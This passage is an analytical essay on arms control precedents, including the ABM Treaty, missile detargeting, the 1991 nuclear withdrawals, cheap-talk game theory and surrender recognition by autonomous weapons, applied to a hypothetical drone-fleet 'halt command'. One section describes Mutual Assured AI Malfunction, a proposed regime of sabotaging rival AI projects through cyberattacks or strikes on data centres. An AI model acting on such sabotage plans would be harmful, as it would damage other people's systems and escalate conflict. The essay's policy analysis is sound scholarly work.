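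Meanwhile, the United States began building a defence of its own. In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech about the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". The University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* summarizes his argument that if the United States built a heavy ABM system, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out. He then announced a light system to defend against China. The example above shows why a light system could seem worthwhile against a small arsenal. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* estimated that for about $4 billion such a system might keep American deaths below two million in an attack by 75 Chinese missiles, and perhaps prevent deaths entirely if China had no more than 25.

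According to a record in the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union agreed that talks would open on 30 September 1968, but it invaded Czechoslovakia shortly after sending its reply, and the talks did not take place. The United States and the Soviet Union met in Helsinki in November 1969, when Richard Nixon was president.

### Parity, doubts and a miscalculated offer

Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, at first doubted that the United States should agree to stay vulnerable. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. He thought a president who feared heavier retaliation might be less resolute in a crisis (Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). His reasoning resembles the north's in the strait, where the side that expects to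 come out ahead has less interest in restraint.

But the American lead was disappearing. In March 1969 Nixon had noted in the margin of a memorandum that the Soviets had "closed the gap". With the two arsenals roughly equal, neither government could expect to escape devastating retaliation, and both might have to pay for defences and then for missiles to defeat the other's defences.

Both sides also doubted that their defences would work. The contractors behind the American system believed that its radars could not tell warheads from decoys. In January 1970 Laurence Lynn, one of Kissinger's aides, warned that critics could accuse the White House of "proceeding with a virtually worthless system". Lynn still wanted to build it, partly to have something to trade. Burr also describes weak support in Congress, where the Senate split evenly in August 1969 over paying for the first two sites and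 the vice president had to break the tie. On the Soviet side, CIA analysts noticed in 1970 that Moscow had scaled back its system, probably because it recognized that a determined attack could swamp or exhaust it.

The tight limits came about partly through a miscalculation. In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr thinks that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get Congress to approve more sites. But the Soviet delegation was interested. American negotiators then spent much of the following year trying to add sites near missile fields, for which Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale".

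### The terms

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The text, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, barred either country from defending its whole territory. It allowed each country two sites, one around the capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A protocol in 1974 cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

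Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space, or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could detect an attack but not guide interceptors across the interior.

Each side could check the other's compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, which the treaty called "national technical means of verification". Article XII forbade interfering with them or deliberately hiding things from them. A joint commission handled complaints. The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

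A hundred interceptors could not stop a retaliatory strike from arsenals of the size both sides were building. McNamara said in 1967 that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons. If a first strike destroyed 90% of them, about 220 would be left, and 100 interceptors with a 70% success rate would stop only 70. The permitted sites also covered a small part of each country, leaving most targets unprotected.

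Kissinger's office predicted in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that critics would call the American ABM sites worthless, while the Soviet Union would get some real protection for Moscow against the smaller Chinese, British and French forces. The treaty also did not end the growth in warheads. Kissinger told members of Congress that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to keep adding missiles, but Burr judges that the treaty may have slowed the offensive competition only marginally.

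### Whether Moscow accepted vulnerability as a principle

In an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara later claimed to have won the argument he began at Glassboro about the link between offence and defence: "So we finally proved that to the Soviets". Historians have disagreed about whether he had. Richard Pipes of Harvard argued in 1977 that Soviet leaders had never accepted mutual deterrence and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Raymond Garthoff, a former executive secretary of the American delegation at the talks, argued the next year that Soviet leaders had accepted it, drawing partly on a restricted Soviet military journal.

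There is evidence for both views. The CIA's *Soviet Public Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967) found that Soviet officials had consistently given the impression, in public and in private, that they were committed to deploying a missile defence. The Soviet Union also kept its defence around Moscow. But in November 1969 its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made almost exactly McNamara's argument, telling the Americans that even a thin defence could grow into one that made a first strike easier.

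Judging by Kissinger's 1969 advice, the United States did not fully accept the principle either. Unredacted (2017) reports that American war plans, both before and after the treaty, called for massive nuclear attacks on Soviet ABM sites at the start of a general war.

The agreement probably did not depend on the two sides sharing a doctrine. A Soviet leader who wanted a working shield could still have signed if he doubted that his own interceptors worked and feared an arms race against a richer country.

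### The American withdrawal and Golden Dome

The treaty lasted almost 30 years. In the 1980s President Reagan wanted to develop defences in space, and his administration's lawyers tried to interpret the treaty as allowing them. The Clinton administration returned to the traditional interpretation. President George W. Bush's advisers openly acknowledged that their plans would break the treaty. They regarded it as a relic of the Cold War and wanted protection against missiles that Iraq or North Korea might build. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

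Between 2001 and 2025 the United States spent more than $67 billion on a limited national missile defence. Successive administrations said it was meant for small arsenals such as North Korea's and that they would rely on deterrence against Russia and China. Sankaran argues that the technology now exceeds this stated limit. For example, American officials once ridiculed Russian worries that a ship-based interceptor could hit long-range missiles, but later scheduled the same interceptor for a test against one. In 2016 President Putin warned that Russia would respond with new offensive weapons.

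In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend the country against missiles from any opponent, including Russia and China. The plan includes interceptors in space, which Article V would have forbidden. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at about $175 billion and said the system would be working before the end of his term.

The limits on offensive weapons have lapsed too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. In that treaty, the two countries had recognized that offensive and defensive arms are linked. No treaty limit now stops Russia from responding to Golden Dome the way North responds to South's interceptors in the example.

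### How far the treaty is a precedent for a halt command

In one respect, the ABM Treaty is evidence against states building a halt command. Under the treaty, each side gave up most of its means of stopping the other's missiles, whereas a halt command would give North a new means of stopping South's boats. American and Soviet leaders could accept the treaty because it made their own missiles more certain to arrive. Strategic Air Command rejected destruct devices because they would have made its missiles less certain to arrive.

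Each country also kept sole control of its own weapons. If the Soviet Union had secretly built a bigger missile defence, the United States could still have launched its missiles, added warheads or bombed the radars. By contrast, a southern fleet halted by a stolen code could do nothing until someone restarted it.

Cheating on the treaty was slow and visible as well. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubted that the Soviets would comply, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, who served with them, insisted in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Moorer* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that they had not. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the Soviet coast and facing the wrong way. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and dismantled it. The radar had taken years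 to build and was still unfinished when it was found, so the United States had plenty of time to respond.

South, by contrast, could disable its halt receivers unseen and within minutes, so a six-month notice period would give North little protection. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, such as the number of neutrons a warhead gives off. They see no comparable way to verify what an AI system will do. Letting inspectors read South's code would bring back the trade-off between openness and security.

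The political conditions of 1972 are more relevant to the strait than the treaty's mechanisms. The two governments signed when their arsenals were roughly equal and both doubted that the missile defences they were giving up would work. A halt command would most likely appeal to navies in a similar position, with comparable fleets and little faith that their autonomous boats would win a fight. But such navies could also copy the treaty more directly by limiting how many armed boats each may base near the strait. Satellites could roughly count the boats in harbour, and neither side would have to install a receiver for the other's halt command. A cap would limit how many boats could join a flash war, but would not stop one that had started.

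### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of accepted vulnerability for AI development. Fujimoto and Benz describe it as a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The sabotage might be a cyberattack that ruins a new model's training or, at the extreme, a strike on a data centre. The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the doctrine behind the ABM Treaty.

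The proposal requires less of a state than a halt command does, because the state would not have to install a switch for its rivals. It would only have to accept that they could probably find their own way to attack its AI projects, and refrain from making those projects impossible to attack.

The main criticism is that nobody knows what should trigger the sabotage. Early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch, but a rival cannot easily tell from outside whether an AI project is about to give its owner a decisive advantage. The rival might sabotage a harmless project and start a needless conflict, or wait for clearer evidence and act too late.

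## Pledges to retarget missiles and withdraw weapons, 1991 to 1994

It is just as hard to tell from outside where a nuclear missile is aimed. In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries, although neither could check that the other had done so. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev had made more expensive promises to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. None of these promises was a treaty. Comparing them helps explain when one navy should believe another that offers to stand down.

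### Missiles set to the ocean

The two presidents made the pledge in the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, 1994) and set a deadline of 30 May. They announced that they would no longer operate their nuclear forces, day to day, as if the two countries were adversaries.

A long-range missile system stores several targets in its computers, and crews choose among them. Detargeting meant changing that setting, according to the White House (1994). Three of the four American missile types would hold no target data. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so crews would set it to an area of ocean. Russia told the United States that its own measures were comparable.

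The Defense Department (1994) announced on 31 May that the United States had completed its part of the detargeting. The department's spokeswoman called detargeting "an important symbolic point" but conceded that nobody could actively verify it and that crews could retarget the missiles fairly quickly.

Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress in March 1997 that Russia had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left their wartime targets in memory. He said a single order over a computer network called Signal-A would restore those targets in ten seconds, and that the United States could re-aim its missiles just as fast. The Federation of American Scientists gives a range of seconds to minutes. Weldon (1997), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*, quoted a letter from William Perry, the previous defense secretary, who admitted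 that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". Weldon, who chaired the hearing, complained that Clinton and his officials had still claimed more than 100 times that Russia no longer targeted American cities.

The best argument for the pledge was that a missile launched by accident would miss. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* thought the agreement made an accidental nuclear war less likely for this reason, while also reporting that Russian military leaders were not at all concerned about it. On Blair's account the argument works for American missiles, which would land in the sea. But a Russian missile launched by accident would switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or a missile silo in Montana. (Blair relied on his own research, which outsiders could not easily check either.)

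The American setting reduces the danger of an accident whether or not Russia believes it is in place, just as the mine timer protects people whether or not they trust the mine's owner. The setting does much less to reassure a rival who fears a deliberate attack.

Governments readily repeated the promise. Britain detargeted its missiles in 1994, and China and Russia made a similar pledge to each other that year. In May 1997 Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Russia would remove the warheads from the missiles it had aimed at NATO countries, which would have been hard to reverse. His aides quickly corrected him, saying that Russia would only stop targeting those countries (Arms Control Association, *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge*, 1997).

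### What a free promise can convey

The detargeting pledge was close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and does not bind them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, and that how much it conveys depends on how far the interests of sender and receiver diverge.

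Suppose that after a clash South needs between zero and ten hours to collect its stray boats, and only South knows how many. North is willing to keep its fleet in port for exactly that long, but South wants one extra hour. If North believed whatever figure South gave, South would always add an hour. North would learn to subtract one, South would then add two, and soon the figure would be useless to North.

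North can still believe a vaguer message. If South reports only "under three hours" or "over three hours", North waits the average time for that range, which is one and a half hours or six and a half. If South needs exactly three hours, it would like four, which is equally far from both waits. It prefers the short wait if it needs less than three hours and the long one if it needs more, so it has no reason to lie. This assumes that North thinks every length equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the error. If South wanted two and a half extra hours or more, even the vague message would be useless.

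Robert Aumann, a game theorist, described a less hopeful case in 1990. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) gives the payoffs, and the table applies them to the strait, with North's payoff first.

| | South halts | South fights |
|---|---|---|
| North halts | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| North fights | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Neither navy is greedy in this game. If North is sure that South will halt, it would rather halt too, because 9 is better than 8. But halting alone is a disaster, so North needs to be very sure. If $h$ is the chance that South halts, North does better by halting when

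$$9h > 8h + 7(1-h)$$

which means that $h$ must be above 7/8, or 87.5%.

North might try to reassure South by radioing that it will halt. But North does better if South halts, whether North itself plans to halt (9 instead of 0) or fight (8 instead of 7). It would send the same message either way, so South learns nothing from it. Aumann concluded that an agreement to choose the best outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

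### When people believe it anyway

People often do better than Aumann's argument predicts. Charness had 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students, play games of this kind for small sums of money. In the version with Aumann's payoffs, pairs reached the best outcome 17% of the time when they could not communicate. When one player first sent the other a note saying what they intended to do, pairs reached it in 77 of 90 cases, or 86%.

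The notes failed when betrayal paid more than cooperation. In a control game, a player with a cooperative partner earned 120 by betraying them and 90 by cooperating. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 12% of those who promised did so.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much less trust even in a game like Aumann's. In their experiments at the University of Manchester, both players sent messages at the same time. Messages raised the share of best outcomes from 5.5% to only 18.5%, and when both players had promised to cooperate, fewer than half of their choices kept the promise. Messages also raised the share of cases in which one player took the risk and the other played safe, which in the strait would mean that one navy halts and the other sinks it, from 27% to 47%.

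One possible reason for the difference is that the reward for deceit was relatively larger in Manchester. A player who meant to play safe gained 200 points there if the other took the risk, while an honest pair gained 300 each by cooperating, compared with 10 and 20 in Barcelona. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including who sent messages and whether they used paper or computers, so it is hard to know what mattered most. The stakes in both were also far smaller than in a military decision.

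Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström gave a theoretical reason for some optimism in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, almost every government would rather not arm if its rival did not, but a few would arm regardless, and neither side knows which kind it faces. Fear of these few can lead many others to arm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of governments would always fight. A nervous government that halts only when it is at least 96% sure its rival will halt would then fight too. If another 5% of governments are this nervous, the chance of meeting one that halts drops to 90%. Governments that need to be 91% sure then fight as well, and so on until nearly all do.

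Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which mutual fear makes an arms race certain, even though hardly any governments want one. But if the governments can talk first, and those that would arm regardless are rare enough, there is also an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. Talking doesn't itself change what either side stands to gain or lose, but it helps because most governments fear that the other side will arm out of fear.

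This fits the accident in the strait fairly well, since neither government ordered the shooting. It fits best before the first shot, when each government can still believe that the other is probably peaceful. Once boats are sinking, North has new reason to think South is one of the rare aggressors. The model shows only that talk can work. Two navies that ignore each other's messages are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by listening to messages that carry no information.

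The order in which players choose a move and send a message is a bigger problem for autonomous weapons. The economist Joseph Farrell argued that Aumann's criticism is compelling if players choose their move before their message, but less clear if they choose the message first. Charness tested this by making some senders fix their move before they wrote the note. The results were not dramatically different from those without notes. Engineers write a boat's firing rules long before any crisis, so a boat that broadcasts a peaceful message is in the same position as these senders. A call between two governments that can still change their boats' orders is closer to the version in which the message came first, where messages worked.

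### Paying to be believed

North can also make its promise more believable by giving something up. Suppose it must sacrifice something worth 1.5 to send the promise. If it then fights, it gets at most 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, which is less than the 7 it could have had by fighting without a promise. If North and South both halt, North gets 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. Only a North that means to halt has a reason to make this sacrifice, so South can believe the promise. South then halts too, because 9 is better than 8, and doesn't need to back a promise of its own with a similar sacrifice.

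A sacrifice like this is a costly signal, an act that a deceiver would lose too much by imitating. In Aumann's game, a deceiver gains 1 from being believed (8 instead of 7) and an honest side gains 2 (9 instead of 7), so the side making the sacrifice must give up between 1 and 2.

The gap exists only because a joint halt is worth more to each navy than a successful surprise attack. If sinking an idle fleet were worth 10, a deceiver would gain 3 from being believed, while an honest side would still gain only 2. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the deceiver would then deter the honest side too. Charness's control game has this structure, and most senders in it broke their word.

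The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A sunk cost, like the 1.5 in the example, is one that a state incurs immediately, whatever it does afterwards. A state that ties its hands arranges to incur a cost later, and only if it breaks its word.

An honest state loses less by tying its hands than by sinking costs. If North would suffer a penalty of 4 for attacking a halted fleet, a surprise attack worth 10 would bring it only 6, which is less than 7. North would then have no reason to deceive South, and it would lose nothing if it kept its promise. So a large enough penalty works even where no sunk cost would.

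Finding someone to impose the penalty is difficult. Voters and other governments might punish a leader for breaking a public promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking one made to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Northern voters might likewise excuse a broken promise that brought victory in the strait. Patell and Guest also point out that a state's intentions can change after it sends a signal, because its leaders and their aims change. A sunk-cost signal sent last year may therefore be weak evidence of what the northern government wants today.

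### The withdrawals of 1991

Bush's measures in 1991 gave up more than retargeting a missile would. In a speech on 27 September, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he ordered the destruction of all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells. He also ordered tactical nuclear weapons removed from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. The next day his defense secretary, Dick Cheney, took 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, and challenged the Soviet leadership to "match their words with their deeds".

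Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar promises. He pledged to eliminate nuclear artillery, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships and multipurpose submarines. Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992.

Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* reports that the United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and destroying them in 2003. About 2,000 of the destroyed weapons were ground-launched shells and missiles. Much less is known about the Soviet cuts, and even estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned all the tactical weapons on their soil to Russia, but Russia has released little information about what it did with its own. The US State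 Department complained about this in 2005 but did not do so again in its 2017 compliance report. NTI describes the pledges as unverifiable and not legally binding, but estimates that they took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service.

Some of the steps were at least partly visible. Bush, for example, asked Moscow to keep its mobile missiles in their garrisons, where American satellites could presumably look for them. Withdrawing thousands of shells from allied countries is also hard to fake, and a government can't restore a dismantled shell in ten seconds.

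But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks from the numbers alone. Bush said in the same speech that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat, so nuclear artillery had lost much of its purpose. The Minuteman IIs were already due for retirement under START, which he had signed that July. He kept nuclear bombs in Europe and stored some of the naval weapons for a future crisis. An American government with hostile plans could have made much the same cuts.

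Moscow also had its own reasons to act. In a November 1991 assessment, excerpted in Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*, the CIA thought Gorbachev's quick response reflected Soviet worries about nuclear security. His promises would remove most of the tactical warheads from the non-Russian republics, several of which were on their way to independence. The CIA expected his pledges, if he carried them out, to put almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads into storage or destroy them, but considered his ability to carry them out "questionable". Both leaders would probably have wanted to get rid of many of these weapons anyway. If so, the withdrawals are weaker evidence for costly signalling than they first appear, because the other side learns less about the sender's intentions from an act that benefits the sender however the other side responds.

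The withdrawals are better evidence for something else, which is that a state can go first when it risks little by doing so. If Moscow had done nothing, the United States would still have had its long-range missiles, its submarines and its bombers. In terms of Aumann's game, halting alone would have brought it something like 6 instead of 0. The condition for halting is then

$$9h + 6(1-h) > 8h + 7(1-h)$$

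and $h$ only has to be above 50%. Bush could afford much more doubt about Gorbachev than North could afford about South if it had to halt its whole fleet at once.

### What a drone fleet could give up

A state can back up a promise by exposing its robot boats and aircraft to the enemy. An underwater drone can surface, where it is easy to see and hit. An aerial drone can land where the enemy can watch it. A fleet can turn on beacons that reveal its positions. These acts hurt a deceiver more than an honest side because they take away the surprise the deceiver was counting on. If North's landed drones take an hour to get back in the air, South has an hour to notice that North is preparing to attack.

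South might attack while North's drone boats are exposed. The 1991 withdrawals suggest surfacing the boats in stages to limit this risk. If each side surfaced five of its fifty boats at a time and one side attacked in the first round, the other would lose at most five boats. A patient deceiver might comply at first and wait for a better moment, as Patell and Guest fear an aggressive state would. But if both sides always expose the same number of boats, the deceiver's own boats also become easier to sink at each stage.

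Each navy could still cheat by surfacing its oldest boats, much as Bush gave up missiles that were already due for retirement. It could also keep a reserve underwater. If South thinks North has fifty boats but it really has seventy, North could surface fifty and then attack with the other twenty. South could reduce this risk by counting the boats in harbour beforehand, but it would need to count them all.

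It is also hard to decide how large a sacrifice to ask for, because the range from 1 to 2 comes from Aumann's payoffs, and real navies don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose South asks for a sacrifice of 1.5 because it thinks North would gain 1 from a surprise attack. If North's planners put the gain at 1.8, North can make the sacrifice and attack anyway. Giving away positions also shows the enemy where the boats patrol, which it can use in a later war. An honest navy that values secrecy highly may refuse to make the sacrifice, and South would then mistake it for a deceiver.

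Most of these signals are also too slow for a flash war. Surfacing or landing can take minutes, and in the earlier example one stray shot became about 58 in less than a minute. The signals would be more useful to two governments that have already stopped shooting and want to show that they don't intend to resume, or that want to prevent a crisis. Even then, a boat that surfaces to show peaceful intent and then opens fire has done something much like a false surrender, and the enemy will be slower to believe the next such signal.

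## Surrender and protected status as signals to enemy machines

When a soldier surrenders by dropping his rifle and raising his hands, the law requires the people shooting at him to stop, even if he was trying to kill them a minute earlier. Armies have therefore long accepted something like a halt command that an enemy can trigger, at least when the person who sends it gives up the fight by doing so.

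The main modern rule is Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This includes people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article also protects people whom attackers should have recognized as out of the fight, so attackers can't excuse themselves by failing to notice an obvious surrender.

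Armies have not always had to spare enemies who surrendered. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, writes that victors in ancient Greece and Rome could kill or enslave them. Medieval knights had to accept each other's surrender and could then demand a ransom, but they owed nothing to common soldiers, to non-Christians or to a city that had refused to surrender before they stormed it. In 1863 President Lincoln issued a code that forbade Union troops to refuse quarter, and by the end of the century accepting surrender was a general enough practice to count as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the 1977 protocol.

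Soldiers on both sides benefit from the rule. Without it, Buchan argues, nobody would have a reason to surrender and battles would end in fights to the death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow adds that the winners gain too, because some of them would have died if the fighting had continued (Sparrow, 2015, *Twenty Seconds to Comply*). An army that shoots people who surrender can also expect the same treatment for its own troops. Surrender is also usually a credible signal, because the soldier who offers it gives up his rifle and leaves the war as a prisoner.

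Faking a surrender avoids that disadvantage, but Article 37 of the protocol bans it as perfidy when it is used to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the laws of war protect you, or him, intending to betray that belief. Camouflage, decoys and false information remain legal because they don't exploit the enemy's respect for the law.

Even people misread surrenders. France's military manual treats a white flag as a sign of surrender, while an American one says it shows only a wish to negotiate. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two of his men walked forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. Argentine fire killed all three. The shots may have come from a different group that had not seen the flag, in which case nobody committed perfidy.

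### Surrendering to a machine

By the usual account, soldiers first surrendered to a drone in 1991, when Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at an American Pioneer. The crew of the battleship Wisconsin was using the unarmed drone to find targets for the ship's guns, and the Iraqis had presumably learned that shelling followed when one flew over.

Kottasová and colleagues describe how the two Russians who surrendered to Ukrainian robots in 2025 raised their hands and followed orders. The Ukrainian commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said his unit took the position without firing a shot.

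In both cases, a person controlling the machine saw on a screen that the men were surrendering and held fire. The episodes suggest that soldiers are willing to surrender to a remotely controlled machine, but they offer little evidence about whether a weapon could recognize a surrender without human help. Zinkevych is not sure that fully autonomous weapons belong on the battlefield, and asks how anyone could be certain that AI would tell friend from foe.

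A robot also has trouble after someone surrenders, because it usually can't take prisoners. According to a legal commentary quoted by Case Matrix Network, the ban on attacking people who surrender covers the interval before the enemy actually holds them. That interval may last a few minutes if infantry are nearby, but if the robot is far ahead of its own troops, it could last hours, or nobody may come at all. Buchan notes that an army must spare people who surrender but doesn't have to detain them, and the protocol even requires captors to release prisoners whom they can't evacuate because of unusual conditions of combat.

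Soldiers might surrender to a robot just to survive the encounter. Sparrow thinks they could rightly take up arms again after a reasonable time if no one arrived to take them prisoner. They would then give up much less by surrendering to a machine than to infantry, so there is less reason to believe the surrender. Sparrow worries that armies would come to suspect every such surrender, which he calls disastrous.

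### Why recognition is hard

Sparrow is willing to assume that a weapon can distinguish a tank from a truck, but he doubts that it can reliably distinguish a tank crew that is fighting from one that has surrendered. The weapon would have to identify what people are doing as well as what they are, perhaps through smoke and in poor light. The signs of surrender also vary between countries and kinds of unit. Sparrow therefore treats recognizing surrender as recognizing an intention, which evolution has made people unusually good at.

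False surrenders make it even harder for a weapon to recognize real ones. If a weapon spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could raise them when it approached and pick up their rifles when it left. A weapon that came under fire just after calling off an attack could probably detect the trick, but it would then need to determine whether the same soldiers were sincere the next time they surrendered.

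Some surrenders are easier to detect. The crew of a tank typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, and a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Sparrow thinks machines might be able to detect these surrenders, and that the most promising policy is to confine autonomous weapons to targets like these vehicles. But that would rule out many of the uses armies want them for.

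Recognizing surrender or protected status matters more the longer a weapon operates alone. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after launch at targets someone has just observed, from weapons on a "long leash", which may search a wide area for weeks. If a ship surrenders while a torpedo is already on its way, the strike is tragic but not criminal, because the person who fired could see that the ship was still fighting. With a long-leash weapon, nobody has checked the targets it finds.

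An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Let $s$ be the chance that a target has surrendered by the time the weapon reaches it, and $f$ the chance that the weapon fails to detect this. The chance of attacking a surrendered target is then

$$s \times f$$

A torpedo that cannot detect surrender has $f = 1$. If the chance that its target surrenders during the run is one in 10,000, the chance of a wrongful hit is also one in 10,000. An underwater drone that hunts for a month and detects four surrenders out of five has $f = 0.2$. If one target in 50 has surrendered by the time the drone finds it, the chance of a wrongful hit is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, or one in 250. A wrongful hit is therefore 40 times as likely with the drone, even though it is better at detecting surrender.

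Sparrow does not settle whether such a risk would be acceptable, or whether a machine should perform as well as soldiers do, as well as they would if they took every reasonable care, or almost perfectly.

### Replies to Sparrow

In a December 2025 article for the Texas National Security Review, Wood (*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*) replies that critics demand more of autonomous weapons than the law requires. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the burden is on the person surrendering, and the attacker has no duty to work out hidden intentions. A machine would only need to detect that the person has stopped fighting and made a recognized gesture, such as raising their hands or lowering a flag.

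Wood says machines can already recognize surrender reliably, and cites South Korean sentry guns that are said to recognize several signs of it. These claims are fairly thin support, since a fixed gun has an easier job than a weapon searching unfamiliar ground. Wood and Sparrow also disagree about aircraft. Sparrow says pilots have no widely agreed way to surrender in the air, while Wood points to waggling the wings, or to a radio call on an open channel when the aircraft are too far apart to see each other.

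He argues more generally that the law binds the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself. A rifle cannot recognize surrender either. The law judges people by the information reasonably available to them, so it requires more of an infantryman clearing a trench than of a pilot flying over it at speed. On this view, a commander has to know where a weapon with poor sensors is legal and where it is not.

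Wood argues that an army can't excuse itself by buying weapons with poor sensors, because commanders may use those weapons in fewer situations. He also accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would violate the ban on denying quarter. So he thinks autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal way to recognize people who are out of the fight, unless commanders use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as a single strike.

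That concession brings Wood close to Sparrow. Both would allow a short, well-aimed attack by a weapon that cannot recognize surrender. For a long patrol, Wood would weigh the risk case by case, while Sparrow still feels it is wrong to launch something that might hit a surrendered target months later. Wood seems right that the law doesn't require mind-reading, but he says less about soldiers who surrender for the second time, when a clear gesture is no longer enough.

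### A surrender signal that weapons can read

Armies could avoid some of these problems by giving soldiers a signal designed for machines. Sparrow considers a "surrender beacon", a device that transmits an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Any autonomous weapon that received it would spare the sender. He finds it plausible that ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles would carry one, less plausible that every infantryman would, and "wildly implausible" that insurgents would.

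The beacon also leaves open whether raised hands still count as surrender. If they do, weapons still have to recognize them. If only the beacon counts, a soldier without a working one cannot surrender to a machine. Sparrow thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable, since no system can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

A beacon would be easy to abuse. A tank crew could switch it on when a weapon approached and off when it had gone, or an army could scatter cheap beacons among its working guns. Digital signatures would not help much, because they would show only that the beacon was genuine, not that the surrender was. Engineers could discourage cheating by designing the beacon to lock the tank's gun permanently when switched on, so that an army would lose the use of a tank by faking a surrender. But the enemy would need to check that the lock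 had worked, and inspectors of a halt command would face the same problem. A lock would also be less of a deterrent to infantry, because a rifle is easily replaced.

This kind of abuse does limited damage, however, because a beacon protects only whoever sends it. Suppose the southern boats in the strait obeyed surrender beacons. A northern destroyer could save itself by transmitting, but the southern boats would go on fighting every other northern ship. With a halt command, one signal would stop the whole southern fleet.

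Nardacci, who founded a campaign called the Human Flag Association, makes a broader case for building surrender recognition into weapons (Nardacci, 2026, *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*). His main argument is that a human supervisor can't prevent a mistake if the weapon identifies and attacks a target faster than a person can react and decide, so the check for surrender has to run at the weapon's own speed. People need roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds to react to a signal they are expecting, and deciding whether to shoot can take seconds.

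In his example, a drone's software sorts people in a city by threat. A fighter raises his hands, but the software has no category for surrender and lists him as "still present in threat zone". The human operator, who relies on the list, approves the attack. A warning that the man might be surrendering could have prevented the attack, even if such warnings were often wrong.

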